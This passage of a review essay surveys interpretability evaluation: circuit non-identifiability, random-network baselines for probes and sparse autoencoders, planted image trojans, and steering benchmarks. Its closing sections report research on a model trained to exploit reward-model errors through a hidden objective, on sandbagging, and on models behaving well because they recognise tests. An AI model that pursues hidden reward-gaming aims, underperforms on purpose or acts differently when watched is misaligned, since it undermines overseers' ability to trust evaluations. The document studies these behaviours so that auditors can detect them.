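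Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Suppose the algorithm first computes "A or B", and some neurons are thought to hold the result. The researcher replaces those neurons' activations with the ones from a run on another input, makes the same swap in the algorithm, and checks whether the two outputs agree. The share of cases where they agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The researchers tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

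The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches in the second approach rose from 8 to 3,700. The medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The counts probably overstate the variety of explanations, because circuits that differ by one spare connection are counted separately, and a circuit only had to be sufficient for the right answer. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which also removes parts of the circuit, might have eliminated many of these circuits. But the second approach used interventions and still couldn't distinguish between two algorithms.

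XOR is also an unusually simple task, with only four possible inputs. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do far more with its components, which may reduce the number further. But the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should explain why.

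### Features that depend on the seed

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise a similar question on real language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features across seeds.

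SAEs trained with ReLU and the penalty on total feature strength were more consistent than *TopK* SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations, but that people shouldn't treat its features as a complete list of those the model uses.

A feature that appears under only one seed can still be accurate. One SAE might have a single feature for dogs where another has separate features for terriers and spaniels, and both could describe the activations well. But if an auditor searches a single dictionary for a feature related to deception and finds none, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception, because training with another seed might have produced one.

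### Maps that can find any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to groups of neurons in fairly simple ways. The theory behind such matching, *causal abstraction*, allows much more complicated maps between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Most researchers use linear maps because they expect networks to store concepts as directions.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. The intuition is that if a layer's activations differ for every input, a powerful enough map can identify the input from them, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and translate the result back into activations. The researcher then attributes to the network an algorithm that the map computed.

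Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights, which can't do the indirect-object task. Their maps still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, so a perfect score means little without a limit on the map's complexity. Requiring the map to be linear is one such limit, but a linear map may miss information the network stores in a more complicated form. The researchers found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

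### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the reply that conflicts between explanations don't matter. An explanation might be good enough if it helps people predict or control the model, even if other explanations would do so equally well. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Explanations can also coexist because they answer different questions, as the gradient and integrated gradients do for $3t - 2t^2$. Nobody needs to choose between them once the question is clear.

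The reply works less well when explanations agree only on the cases researchers have tested. For example, a model might refuse to help with a cyberattack because the request is harmful or because the prompt looks like a safety test. Both explanations predict a refusal in every safety test, but they make opposite predictions about a harmful request that doesn't look like a test. An auditor can't treat them as equally good just because both have predicted every result correctly so far.

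Conflicting explanations can be tested by finding an input or an intervention for which they predict different results, as Leavitt and Morcos had recommended. Gao and colleagues' long lists were one such test, since an explanation in which the model counted brackets exactly wouldn't have predicted the mistake.

The XOR network has no new combinations of inputs to try, and both algorithms passed every swap. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter rules, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and leaving out any component requires causal evidence.

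## Random-network baselines and misleading findings inside models (2019–2026)

When a method finds an algorithm in a network with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted maps did, the finding can't reflect anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues applied this reasoning to saliency maps in 2018. Researchers studying the internals of language models also began to test their methods on cases where there was nothing to find, first with probes and later with sparse autoencoders.

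### Giving a probe a meaningless task

A probe that labels nouns and verbs correctly may have learned the labels by itself. If a network's activations only identify each word, a large enough probe can memorise that "cat" is a noun and "ran" is a verb, and score well even if the network has learned nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They started with a real task, labelling each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, and built a meaningless *control task* from it:

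1. Draw one label at random for each word in the vocabulary.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random labels.

"Cat" might always count as an adverb and "ran" as a plural noun. Knowing English doesn't help with this, so the probe has to memorise the words one by one. Hewitt and Liang then calculated

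$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that uses recurrent networks.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with a weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
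| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't help on this task, but shrinking the hidden layer did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

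Choosing a probe was harder when the task was to find the grammatical links between words. A probe with one large hidden layer scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a simpler one, but the larger probe scored 93.0% on the random version of the task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may still want the larger probe, because some information about grammar may be stored in a form that simple probes can't detect.

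They also probed an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. A linear probe labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so by accuracy alone, ELMo's training seems to have added almost nothing. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. Hewitt and Liang think the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, which are harder to identify from ELMo's second layer.

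These results also reveal a weakness of selectivity. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the same kind of linear probe learned 75.7% of the random labels from the untrained network but only 65.2% from ELMo's second layer. The control score therefore depends on how easily the activations identify words as well as on the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem. Its new prompt-based probe got 74.48% of the random labels right, so it appeared to be the least selective probe in the paper, but another test there had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that performance on random labels depends only on the probe.

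Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need baselines but objected to control tasks. A control task always gives a word the same label, whereas in real English a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table is therefore the best possible solution to a control task, and the task hardly resembles language. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring compression instead, which is roughly how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already had the activations. Arbitrary labels need a long message even if a large probe can memorise them. Voita and Titov reported that this measure, unlike selectivity, didn't require careful tuning of the probe.

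Hewitt and Liang don't cite Adebayo and colleagues. They name a 2018 paper by Zhang and Bowman as the closest earlier work. That paper found that untrained networks did almost as well as trained ones at labelling parts of speech, though the gap widened when the probe had fewer examples to learn from. Language researchers were therefore already comparing trained networks with random ones, and didn't need to get the idea from work on saliency maps.

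Later researchers who adopted control tasks credited Hewitt and Liang, whom Barez and colleagues cite when explaining the method in their safety survey. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so position doesn't help distinguish successes from failures. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average difference in area under the ROC curve was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

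### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have no labels to memorise, but they can also produce findings that don't depend on what a network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

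They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a model with new random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones;
- the same, except that it kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input;
- a control, which kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding.

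For each SAE, they automatically scored the interpretability of 100 features, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write and test descriptions of them. The scores for the trained and random models were close to each other and much further from the control's. Standard measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations showed broadly the same pattern.

The control explains much of this. In a random network, the token "papers" still has the same embedding every time it appears, and the random layers turn it into a recognisable pattern that an SAE can find and a language model can describe. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "papers", and its description was accurate. In the control, each occurrence gets a new embedding, so there is no consistent pattern to find.

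Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a sum of equally few directions with the same strengths. Random weights change the directions but keep the sparse structure that an SAE looks for. In their experiments with small random networks, the outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs weren't, so random layers may also create some of this structure. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

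The features of trained and random models did differ in a way the scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. It stayed low in the random ones. Some features of the 6.9-billion-parameter trained model also had both a high entropy and a high score, which means that the description covered a varied set of tokens. Averages over all features hid them.

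Some of the descriptions were also bad. One feature of a random network responded most strongly to the letters "lat", in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", but Llama described it as "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". The average score also hardly depended on the quality of the SAE. On the one-billion-parameter model, very small SAEs were clearly worse at reconstruction, yet their features scored about as well as those of the standard SAEs.

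Heap and colleagues changed their claim along with the title. In an early version, they concluded that SAEs offer limited insight into the computations a model has learned. In the later version, they fault the scores and explicitly don't claim that SAEs on trained models fail to find anything meaningful. The later reading is better, because the entropy results show that the SAEs did find different things in the two kinds of model. Heap and colleagues also report that Bricken and colleagues in 2023, and another group led by Karvonen in 2024, had obtained results that suggested the opposite. Their own evidence comes from one family of models, with descriptions written by one model.

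They cite Adebayo and colleagues' saliency checks, so this counts as adoption of an earlier critique. The check took about seven years to reach SAEs in this form, but SAEs for language models had only been popular since 2023.

### Leaving the model alone and randomising the SAE

An SAE can also get a good score without learning much itself. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by keeping the trained language model and fixing parts of the SAE at random values. An SAE has an *encoder*, which decides when each feature is active, and a *decoder*, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They tried three restrictions:

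- *Frozen decoder*: the directions stay random, and the encoder learns.
- *Frozen encoder*: the SAE learns the directions and each feature's activation threshold, but the rest of the encoder stays random.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction may move, as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

They trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and ran four tests. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations, where 1 is perfect. The interpretability score, again automated, is the share of passages that a language model judged correctly. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment. Causal editing swaps feature values to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing its answer that Parisians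 speak French.

| Test and type of SAE | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | Soft-frozen decoder 0.79, frozen encoder 0.60, frozen decoder 0.58 |
| Interpretability (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | Soft-frozen decoder 0.88 |
| Sparse probing (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | Frozen decoder 0.70, frozen encoder 0.65 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | Soft-frozen decoder up to 0.78, frozen encoder 0.63, frozen decoder 0.57–0.62 |

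JumpReLU and BatchTopK are two ways of deciding which features count as active. Guessing would give 0.5 on the interpretability and probing tests.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. This conclusion is fair for the soft-frozen decoder baseline but too strong for the others, which did much worse at reconstruction and causal editing. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

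The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was at right angles to it:

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,c$$

Here $r$ is the random start and $c$ is the concept, both of length 1. The SAE can therefore learn a lot while staying "near" its random start. Its success is still evidence that an SAE can score well without finding exactly the right directions.

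The version with a frozen decoder did well at probing because probing uses only the feature's activity, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was still trained. The frozen encoder's result of 0.65 is more surprising, but Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will line up with a property by chance.

They also tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations whose underlying directions they knew. Each activation was a vector of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 features. A direction counted as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it.

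When all directions were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and BatchTopK found only three out of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

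The rarest directions appeared about once in 316,000 samples, so it isn't surprising that the SAEs missed them. The result for equally common directions is more damaging, because TopK's success shows that an SAE could have found them. An SAE can evidently rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions. Unlike the artificial features, real ones also tend to occur together, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery even harder.

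They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general, and suggest that any new design should clearly beat the frozen versions. Their title echoes *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, but they don't cite it. They do cite Heap and colleagues, so they may have met the idea through research on SAEs. They don't say they came up with the test independently, so this isn't clearly a rediscovery.

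### Misleading findings in trained networks

Random baselines can't catch every mistake, because a finding may depend on what the network learned and still be mislabeled. Suppose a neuron responds to any sentence with a number in it. In sports reports, the sentences that activate it most will be full of match scores, and in a cookbook they will be full of quantities. A researcher who reads only the sports reports may call it a football neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that individual neurons in the language model BERT can create this *interpretability illusion*, seeming to encode a concept that changes with the dataset.

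A trained neuron like this could easily get a higher automated score than a random one if the test passages came from the same collection as the passages used to write its description. Testing the description on a different collection is a better check.

Interventions can mislead too. In *subspace patching*, researchers copy only part of an activation from one run into another, usually the part that lies along a chosen direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in 2023 that this can change the model's answer by activating a pathway the model wasn't using.

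Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower prompt and −1 for the Colosseum prompt, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both prompts, but later layers would answer "Paris" if it rose to 1. The researcher patches along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$:

| Activation passed to later layers | Value | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Colosseum run, unchanged | $(-1, 0)$ | Rome |
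| Colosseum run, patched along the diagonal | $(0, 1)$ | Paris |
| Colosseum run, patched with the whole Eiffel Tower activation | $(1, 0)$ | Rome |

The diagonal patch changes the answer by combining a number that differs between the prompts but has no effect on the answer with one that affects the answer but is the same in both prompts. This makes the direction seem to be where the model stores the city. Patching the whole activation exposes the problem in this example, because the answer stays at "Rome". The risk is greater when a program searches for the direction that changes the answer most, because it might find a direction like this one.

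### Dead salmon in a language model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of comparisons and some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the dead-salmon demonstration with a randomly initialised BERT. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked in each layer for patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a probe also predicted sentiment better than chance. The correlations are easy to dismiss because the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, but this does not explain away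 the probe's result. A random network still passes on some information about which words it received, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment.

The paper separates four kinds of failure that people often lump together:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the seed, the sample or too many uncorrected comparisons | The significant correlations in the random BERT |
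| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A linear explanation of XOR |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The XOR network with thousands of interpretations |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | A probe can read sentiment, so the network must compute it |

To deal with the random BERT, the researchers propose a statistical test. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and on $B$ networks with random weights, then calculate

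$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get $p$ below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

They tried this with 100 random networks on three probing tasks. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia's activations. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the last trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

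A null result in this test means that the probe can't separate what the trained layers computed from what was already in the words. The layers may still contain the information. In the sentiment test, the trained network's lead over the random ones grew in later layers, so a larger or better-designed test might have found a difference.

A test that randomises all the weights can still leave some dead-salmon artefacts, although the paper says it cannot. At a threshold of 0.05, as many as one random network in 20 can pass, and a researcher who tests a dozen layers has a dozen chances of a false positive. The test therefore needs a correction for multiple comparisons, as the salmon data did.

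Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to test whether a result depends on that block, or use a partly trained model to test whether the result appeared late in training. Many of these checks take little compute, even for large models, because they don't require retraining the network.

None of them solves non-identifiability, which the researchers consider the deepest of the four problems. Their example has the same redundancy as $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input $X$, and either can make the output 1. Circuits with only $A$ or only $B$ are equally faithful and equally small, but interventions can rule both out. Setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 makes the model output 1, whereas the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. The same test on $B$ rules out the circuit with only $A$. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to try. The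 researchers recommend reporting all the explanations that remain instead of picking one.

The paper cites Adebayo and colleagues on saliency maps, and it credits the comparison with random networks to studies of probes, including one that Hewitt co-wrote, and to the statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. It is therefore a clear example of adoption, although it justifies interpretability by the need for transparency and accountability in high-stakes uses of AI, not specifically by the dangers of advanced systems.

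## Testing interpretability on real tasks (2023–2026)

When several explanations fit a network equally well, it helps to study a network whose correct explanation is already known. Researchers can make one by training a network to misbehave in a way they choose. They then check whether an interpretability tool helps other people discover the planted behavior. These tests also bring research closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded level, where people use explanations to do a real job.

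### Planted triggers in image classifiers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 image classifier for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Stephen Casper also argued that finding a deceptive model is nearly the same problem as finding a trojan. To plant the trojans, the team trained the network further on ImageNet after altering a small share of the images, about one in 3,000 for each patch or style trigger. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

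| Type | Example of a trigger | The network then answers | How often the triggers of this type work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley pasted into any picture | "Bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Any picture redrawn in the style of elephant skin | "Ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A photograph that happens to contain a fork | "Cicada" | 31–43% |

Some triggers needed a particular kind of picture. A green star produced "orangutan" only on a picture of a wallet.

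The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images containing a patch. They measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and the patch's true position, and used an edge detector as the baseline, as Adebayo and colleagues had done in 2018. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including the gradient map and LIME, did slightly better on average, while the remaining ten, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did no better.

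A faithful map could score badly here, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' example of a box drawn around a car, for instance if the network recognises the smiley by its eyes. Occlusion may also have had an advantage, since it covers whole regions and the trigger was compact. But the test made the task easier for every method by supplying pictures with the smiley. An engineer who already has such pictures could run the network on them and notice that it keeps classifying them as "bullfrog".

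Finding a trigger is harder without a picture that contains it. Casper and colleagues tested nine *feature synthesis* methods on this problem. These methods construct or assemble pictures that push the network towards a chosen answer. The nine included feature visualisation and several methods from research on attacking networks. Ten groups of 100 people took part. Nine groups each saw pictures from one method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from a list of eight, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

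No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average, and none reliably exposed the style triggers. The group that saw all the pictures did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. Visualising neurons inside the network helped less than visualising the output neuron for the target class, perhaps because the inner neurons also respond to many unrelated things.

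SNAFUE, which the researchers had invented, was among the best methods. It generates artificial patches that fool the network, searches about 265,000 natural image patches for ones that produce similar activations, and keeps those that fool the network best. The researchers also ran it on an ordinary classifier with no planted trojans and found a real bug, in which adding a cat to a picture of an envelope can make the network label it "carton".

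Choosing from eight options is easier than identifying an unlisted fault. Casper and colleagues also warn that networks learn planted associations unusually strongly, so real bugs may be harder to find. They cite Doshi-Velez and Kim for the idea that tests should measure whether a tool helps with useful tasks, and a 2021 Alignment Forum post by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger that proposed difficult debugging tasks. The idea reached them from both explainable AI and safety research.

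### Faults the user doesn't know about

XAI researchers had already begun to test explanations as debugging tools. The position paper *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) argued that researchers should evaluate explanations by how much they help with tasks such as finding a model's flaws. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier then labelled pictures of the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds, and the attribution maps correctly highlighted them.

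The maps were less useful to people. In a separate study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. With integrated gradients, the median rating was 3 for both a sound model and one that relied on backgrounds. Gradient maps did better, with medians of 4 and 2, but some participants still recommended the faulty model. Participants rejected models trained on wrong labels more firmly, mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

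Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied users who didn't already suspect a specific signal, such as the background, and so didn't know where to look. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. They trained models to depend on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one group of participants about possible misleading signals but not the other.

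None of the three kinds of explanation helped people detect the problem without the warning. Even with it, only *concept activation* helped, and only for visible signals. This method measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies. Attribution maps could also raise false alarms by highlighting a tag that the model didn't use. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) claims in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown signals, and it proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on that task.

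The distinction matters for AI safety because auditors often can't predict what a dangerous model would be hiding, and a method that only confirms suspicions will miss problems nobody suspected.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to offer a solution, since they produce a list of features without anyone specifying what to look for. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported using SAEs to try to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. The SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, which need much less compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team made fundamental research on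 SAEs a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Two members of the DeepMind team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, were co-authors. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard kinds of classifier that used the original activations.

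The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. In a hypothetical case, the SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and the best ordinary probe scores 0.90, so the practitioner picks the SAE probe. If the two then score 0.87 and 0.89 on new data, having the SAE available has made the result worse by 0.02. Counting only the tasks on which an SAE did well would be misleading because it would leave out such losses.

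With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no meaningful average advantage with as few as two training examples, with highly unequal classes, or with up to half of the training labels flipped at random. They might have helped in these conditions, because a short list of meaningful features should make it harder for a probe to learn spurious patterns from poor data. On eight tasks where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

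Earlier work at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their own probes read only the last token of a text, and SAE probes beat the ordinary ones on 2.2% of tasks. Anthropic's had used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When they copied this, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time. They then gave the ordinary probe a way to use the whole text as well:

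$$\text{score} = \sum_t \operatorname{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and the learned parameters $q$ and $v$ determine, respectively, which tokens the probe attends to and what it detects in them. Adding this baseline reduced the SAE probes' share of wins to 8.7%. More than half of their apparent advantage had come from comparing a probe that used the whole text with one that used a single token.

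The same thing happened when an SAE seemed to reveal labeling errors in a well-known grammar dataset. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, and it was active on many sentences that the dataset labels as correct. Three language models, voting together, judged about a quarter of a sample of the labels to be wrong. But logistic regression on the original activations also flagged ungrammatical sentences labeled as correct. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

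These experiments test SAEs as classifiers, which Kantamneni and colleagues accept is only a proxy for how useful SAEs are. Even a perfect list of the model's features might help a probe only a little, because a linear probe can already combine the activations in whatever way the task needs. An auditor with no labelled examples can't train a probe, but might still learn something from browsing an SAE's features.

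### Steering compared with asking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) examined whether SAEs help people control a model. It tested several methods, including SAEs, on 500 concepts. The SAEs and the descriptions of their features came from public collections for two Gemma models. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a language model wrote texts that contained it. *Detection* meant distinguishing these texts from others, including some that used a related word in a different sense. *Steering* meant making a Gemma model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated requests.

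Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the request, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, so is the overall score, which means a model that can only repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" scores 0.

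One of the simplest competing methods was *difference in means*, which subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. If the average is $(3, 1)$ with the concept and $(1, 1)$ without it, the resulting direction is $(2, 0)$. This direction can be used both to steer the model and to detect the concept. Other competing methods included LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights, and ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues that learns a direction for steering and detection at once.

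| Method | Detection (guessing gives 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

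Prompting the model to mention the concept worked far better than changing its activations through an SAE. Difference in means, which needs only a small set of labelled examples, also beat the SAEs on both tests.

The two SAE rows suggest that bad feature descriptions caused much of the trouble with detection. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using the labelled examples instead of its automatic description, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the poor results partly reflect these descriptions, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Steering didn't improve, however, and the better detection score was only slightly above the 0.914 reached by a program that counted the words in the text without using the model.

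In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* was unfair to SAEs. When they selected and labelled features with their own supervised procedure, SAEs steered nearly as well as LoRA. This is a substantial improvement, but LoRA was well behind prompting in the original *AxBench* results. Using supervision also gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, which can find concepts without labels.

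Prompting should do well at introducing a topic, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. The result is weaker evidence about cases where a prompt can't be trusted, such as asking a deceptive model to reveal its plans. Researchers need to test those cases on a model that has something to hide.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) designed such a test at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in a *reward model*, which scores answers during training. They first taught the language model about a set of invented errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. It also exploited errors that they had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggested that it had acquired the general aim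 of getting high scores from the reward model.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all uncovered the objective. Between them they used SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

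The game is much closer to a real audit than a multiple-choice survey is, because the investigators were experts who could choose their own methods and had no list of possible answers. But the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show how much either contributed. The training data included text about the reward model's errors, and an auditor who found it wouldn't have needed to understand any activations. Only one team was in the restricted condition, so its failure could have been partly bad luck.

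*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the auditing-game format to *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. Developers have also begun to use internal evidence to assess their own models. Anthropic's researchers analysed internal activations in their 2025 safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one of their concerns was that the model might recognise when it was being tested. If suppressing that recognition makes a model behave worse, its good behaviour in tests depends partly on knowing that it is being tested. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points out that simple steering worked better for this purpose than more complex methods.

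### The pragmatic turn and its critics

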